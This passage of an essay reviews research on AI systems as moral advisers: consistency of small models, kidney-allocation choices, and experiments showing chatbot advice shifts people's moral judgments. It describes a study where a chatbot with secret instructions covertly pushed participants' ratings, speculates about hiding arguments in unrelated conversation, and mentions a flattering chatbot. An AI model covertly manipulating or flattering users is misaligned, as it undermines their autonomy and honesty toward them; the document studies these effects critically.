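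Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts in a group often argued for opposite sides. One prompt described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and asked, "Is this morally correct?" Another asked the same question after describing telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, so "this" referred to telling the truth rather than to lying. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. One model said the right choice depended on motives and consequences when given the first prompt, and on weighing honesty against harm when given the second. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict, but most readers would probably see two vague answers that could both be true.

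The models were also small (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems now available. They are more relevant to people who want to keep their moral data at home, since they can run models of about this size on their own computers.

In a second study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between two patients who needed the same kidney, as people had done in earlier experiments. In one part, each model made 14 choices 60 times. People departed from the majority choice in 17.3% of their answers, while the eight models compared did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. The human figure reflects differences between people, so it doesn't show that any one person wavered, though Keswani and colleagues found that individuals do waver on such choices.

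The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, an option people used much more often. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. Some models in effect followed a single rule. Two versions of DeepSeek always favoured the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker. Like the DeepSeek models, people generally put age first, but they sometimes chose an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had a serious illness.

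More coin flips would not necessarily be better. In a university news report, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to be the one who decides. If so, some of the people who flipped a coin may have had a view about who should get the kidney. Still, a model that almost never reports a tie is a poor guide for someone whose beliefs support two outcomes equally well, because it would probably give her only one of them.

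The two studies are compatible, because a model can give the same answer to the same prompt nearly every time and still give a different answer when the wording changes. A user who asked only once would see a confident verdict and not know whether another wording would have reversed it. She could check by asking again with the opposite emphasis, or a designer could have the system do this automatically and report any disagreement.

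Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether further training would make models more like people. They trained four models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and had them predict other choices by the same people. Without the coin-flip option, the best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a decision tree (a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of questions). With the coin-flip option, the models learned to express indecision, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers were for cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

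That training pooled everyone's choices, but iSAGE would have to learn one person's values. When Dickerson and colleagues showed models a few examples of an individual's choices, the models failed to recover that person's preferences. iSAGE would have much more material, so this doesn't show that it would fail. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a system that can't tell when its user is torn might present her with a settled view that she doesn't hold.

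### Rules for deployed assistants

Most people who ask a computer for moral advice today use general-purpose assistants, whose developers set their own rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it also uses to train them. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same.

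These rules for an adviser would count against pressing the woman to accept a verdict, but they don't specify what Claude should do if she asks it to make her seven beliefs consistent. Claude could give a balanced account of the arguments about animals and still present only one of the three ways to keep five of her beliefs. To respect her right to choose, it would also have to notice the other two and tell her about them.

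## How advice from AI systems changes moral judgments

An AI system that leaves the decision to its user is an adviser only if the user weighs its output. In several experiments on moral advice from chatbots, many participants shifted their judgments towards the advice without seeming to weigh it much.

### Advice with and without reasons

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, three German researchers asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes advised for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They showed these answers to people who then judged Push, the case in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Among those who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing him when it was in favour and 25% when it was against, as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025)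 recall in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*.

The later paper tests whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people. Some participants read a recommendation followed by several sentences of argument, and others read only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". They analysed the answers of 1,269 people recruited online in the United States.

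| Advice | Approved of pushing after advice in favour | Approved of pushing after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference, whatever the source of the advice. The analysis left out anyone who couldn't say afterwards what the advice was or who gave it. People who ignored the advice were probably more likely to be left out, so the gaps between the two columns may be somewhat too large.

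Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are distressing, so people take any way out and justify it afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than followers of the moral advisor rated the advisor's, yet they found the same advice more plausible, as if to make up for the lack of authority. This explanation is possible, but the experiment didn't measure distress. People may instead have expected less of a chatbot and been more impressed.

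Whether to push a man off a bridge is also an unusual question to ask advice about. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, instead used everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Landes also co-wrote the defence of "inspiration machines", and these experiments test whether chatbots work as inspiration machines in practice. Participants in the UK answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

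In the second of three experiments, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems, and then saw its advice on the dilemma. On the other problems, half of them got sensible advice and the rest got advice designed to be useless. For example, when one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version far lower, but its advice on the dilemma, which was the same as the sensible version's, was just as persuasive. Among people who had used the sensible version, advice to be selfish moved answers about 18 points toward selfishness, and advice to be altruistic moved them about 6 points toward altruism.

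Philosophers worry that nobody can check a moral expert's track record. These participants had just seen something like a track record, and it had no detectable effect on how much they followed the advice.

The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. It gave either good reasons, no reasons beyond a restatement of the dilemma, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selling online, and adding good reasons did not significantly increase the effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if nothing about it looks obviously wrong, a rule they call "seems good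 enough".

Good reasons may still have helped a little. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of 3 points. The reasons for taking an extra $100 are also obvious, so people who read only the recommendation could have thought of them on their own. The result might be different if the adviser knew something they didn't, such as what a caged hen can feel.

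It is still worth asking an arbitrator for reasons that people can check, but people who are given such reasons may not check them. These participants caught what Raz called clear mistakes, which anyone can see without redoing the reasoning. None of the absurd arguments was subtle, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice if an arbitrator overlooked one of their commitments. Better arguments from newer models might not change much either, if people hardly use the arguments they already get.

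### Arguing against a person's own verdict

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) first asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan to judge Switch and Push. An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing arguments for the opposite one. About 32% of participants reversed their verdict on Switch, and about 37% did so on Push.

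Some participants in the study by Tamura and colleagues might have changed their answers without the AI's arguments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint within a week, although nobody had argued with the participants. Tamura and colleagues had no group that answered twice without arguments in between, and none that heard the arguments from a person, so their figures don't isolate the effect of the arguments or of the AI.

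Older people reversed more often than students (39% against 23% on Switch), but the overall difference between the age groups was not quite statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret, because 84% of the students had used a language model before and only 12% of the older group had. The best predictors of a reversal were having found the verdict difficult and, on Switch, having been unsure of it. How much people trusted AI in general made no detectable difference.

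This study also provides a rough baseline for the bridge experiments. Before hearing any argument, 27% of the Japanese participants approved of pushing the man, close to the figure for Americans whom ChatGPT had advised against it. So the advice against pushing may have changed few minds, while the advice in favour persuaded more than half of the people who would otherwise have disapproved. In Japan, only about a third reversed. The samples differ too much for a firm conclusion, but one likely reason for the difference is that the Americans got the advice before committing to an answer. If so, a Socratic assistant that asks for the user's view first would give her some protection.

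### Changes that last two weeks

Neither of those studies followed people for longer than a session. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did, with 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint of five, and for strictness if it was below. For four other acts, which served as a control, a second chatbot kept the conversation off morality.

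| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Control conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The effect seems to have lasted over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues write that it grew stronger, and the averages did drift further, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. On average, people came to think the acts somewhat more or less wrong but stayed on the same side of the midpoint. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently.

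The design leaves room for another explanation. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, whatever happens in between. The control ratings would not reveal this, because averaging high and low ratings together would cancel out their movements. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but with so few participants, the result needs repeating with a chatbot that argues away from the middle.

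The claim that participants were unaware of the chatbot's purpose is weaker. It is based on the fact that participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a view and still like it just as much, and the researchers did not report asking participants whether they had noticed.

If the result holds up, it weakens the case for justifying a verdict by the person's later agreement. Participants still held their new ratings two weeks after talking with the chatbot, yet the same technique had made some judgments stricter and others more lenient. The direction in which the chatbot pushed depended on the participant's initial rating, not on which view was right.

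### Hidden aims and hidden arguments

The Hong Kong chatbot hid its aim but argued openly, in a conversation entirely about the act participants were judging. A chatbot could also hide its arguments, for instance by slipping an occasional remark against someone's opinion into conversations about other things. That might have much less effect, because people may need to attend to an argument, or at least a recommendation, before it changes their answer. The Hong Kong experiment tested only full conversations, so we can't tell from it whether occasional remarks would have less effect.

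The subject probably matters too. Few participants in Hong Kong can have had a settled opinion about the manager, and he was unlikely to come up in conversation over the next two weeks. Beliefs about eating animals are probably more settled, because people act on them at nearly every meal. So the woman who accepts both s2 (there is nothing wrong with making animals suffer for food) and s4 (buying eggs from caged hens is wrong) might be harder to persuade permanently than the students were. But she is unsure, and participants in Japan who were unsure were easier to persuade.

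If people have to pay attention to a recommendation before it changes their judgment, a verdict that someone asks for and reads closely is a bigger risk than hints given gradually. That would be mildly reassuring about manipulation, but not about arbitration, since people go to an arbitrator to get a verdict.

### Distrust that makes little difference

People often say they don't want moral advice from a machine. In Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, 642 people read dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. One group had to choose between a human expert and an AI before seeing any advice, and chose the AI for 27% of the dilemmas. A second group read Appiah's answer and one by GPT-4, each labelled with its source, and preferred GPT-4's for 47% of the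 dilemmas. A third group read the same answers without labels and preferred GPT-4's for 54%.

The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the question changed. The first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, and the second said which answer was more useful. The other two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the 7-point gap between them is a fair measure of how much the label reduced preference for the AI's answers. The researchers had also shown GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would copy his style.

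In four of the dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah gave clear instructions in these cases, while GPT-4 was more abstract. This is a small, after-the-fact observation, but it suggests that readers may think less of an adviser who leaves the decision to them.

According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the AI's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If he is right, readers' approval is a poor test of moral advice. In Huckleberry Finn's Missouri, most people would have approved of advice that matched average opinion, even though it would have kept Jim enslaved.

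Other studies distinguish trust from influence more directly. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read identical advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable but were equally persuaded by both. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules rather than consequences. The stronger influence of rule-based advice fits with research by Myers and Everett, described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, which found that people distrust utilitarian advisers and expect an AI to be utilitarian.

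People's own accounts of how advice affected them are therefore weak evidence of its effect. Many participants in the laptop experiment said that the chatbot hadn't affected their answer, although on average the answers had shifted. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly. Those accounts may be accurate, but they could be mistaken in the same way.

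Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict depended partly on whether it fitted what they already believed. This usually protects a person's existing view, but it gives much less protection to someone with inconsistent beliefs, because opposing verdicts would each fit something she accepts.

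### Asking for a verdict

Outside the laboratory, people choose what to ask chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted personal questions to chatbots by whether the user asks for an answer, which they call "oracle" use, or for help in reaching one.

| Task | Oracle request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
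| Judging what is right or reasonable | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Can you make my email more concise" |

A language model classified about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, and 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. In both public collections, more than 90% of the requests in the first two rows asked for an answer. Requests about what to do or how to express something were split more evenly. Among the 52 Americans, the share of personal questions that asked for an answer rose over time. It also rose within individuals, so the trend doesn't merely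 reflect new people joining. Personal questions that asked for an answer stayed flat as a share of everything these people typed, partly because they asked the chatbot to write fewer personal messages for them.

Most of these questions were not moral ones, and the prompts don't show whether people accepted the answers or what they did next. The 52 donors were also an unusual group, since only 139 of the 932 people who started the screening survey qualified.

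Before seeing the analysis, only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used AI for most. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking, and to underestimate how often they asked the chatbot what to think or do. Afterwards nearly all of them accepted the results as accurate, and two-thirds expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" About half thought they used AI the right amount, and 23 thought they used it more than they would like. Nineteen planned to ask for fewer verdicts, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

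Someone who types "Is it wrong to buy these eggs?" has asked for an opinion, so a chatbot that gives one has her permission. An arbitrator also needs her agreement that its answer will settle the matter. People who don't realise how often they ask for verdicts have hardly agreed to be bound by them, and neither has someone who moves towards a recommendation while believing that it had no effect on her. A system could ask whether she wants considerations, an opinion or a decision. It would also have to tell her that she is dealing with an AI, because she can't agree to an arbitrator without knowing who or what it is. Meincke and colleagues raise the possibility of letting people engage with the arguments before revealing the source, while warning that this raises questions about manipulation. That might be a fair way to give advice, but it wouldn't let her consent to arbitration.

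A chatbot's behaviour also affects what people ask of it. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them, or one that did neither. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one, and 4.4% to the one that did neither. The differences are small, but the chatbots probably caused them, because the trial assigned people to chatbots at random.

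The same researchers trained models to give fewer verdicts and more help with thinking. When 198 people compared the answers, they preferred the new models' answers only 46% of the time. When asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation, they picked the new models' answers 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. So a company that trains its assistant on users' immediate preferences would probably end up with one that gives more verdicts and less help with thinking.

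### Conflicts people already have

In all the persuasion experiments, the chatbot argued for a view that the researchers had picked, and the researchers recorded no moral conflict that participants were already trying to resolve. By contrast, someone who asks for help with the conflict between s2 and s4 already has reasons on both sides and knows that at least one of her beliefs has to change. A comparison or a distinction may help her more than an argument for one side.

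Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a real decision they were unsure about, such as one about work or a relationship, with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another person. Both partners were language models. People asked for verdicts in 20% of their messages to the partner labelled as an AI and 11% of their messages to the one labelled as a person, but the two partners also behaved differently, so the label may not explain the whole gap. The study did not measure whether the conversations helped, and someone can be undecided about a job without having inconsistent beliefs.

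*Fallible but improvable* reports experiments, without an adviser, in which many people whose judgments conflicted became more consistent when they saw both cases on one screen. A new study could combine the two designs by recruiting people who hold a pair of beliefs like s2 and s4 and agree that they conflict, then randomly assigning them to four groups. An AI would tell one group to give up the first belief and another to give up the second. A third group would get both options with the case for each, and a fourth would only see the two beliefs side by side. If most people in the first two groups gave up whichever belief the AI named, and still defended the result a month later, their agreement would be very weak evidence that the AI had chosen correctly.
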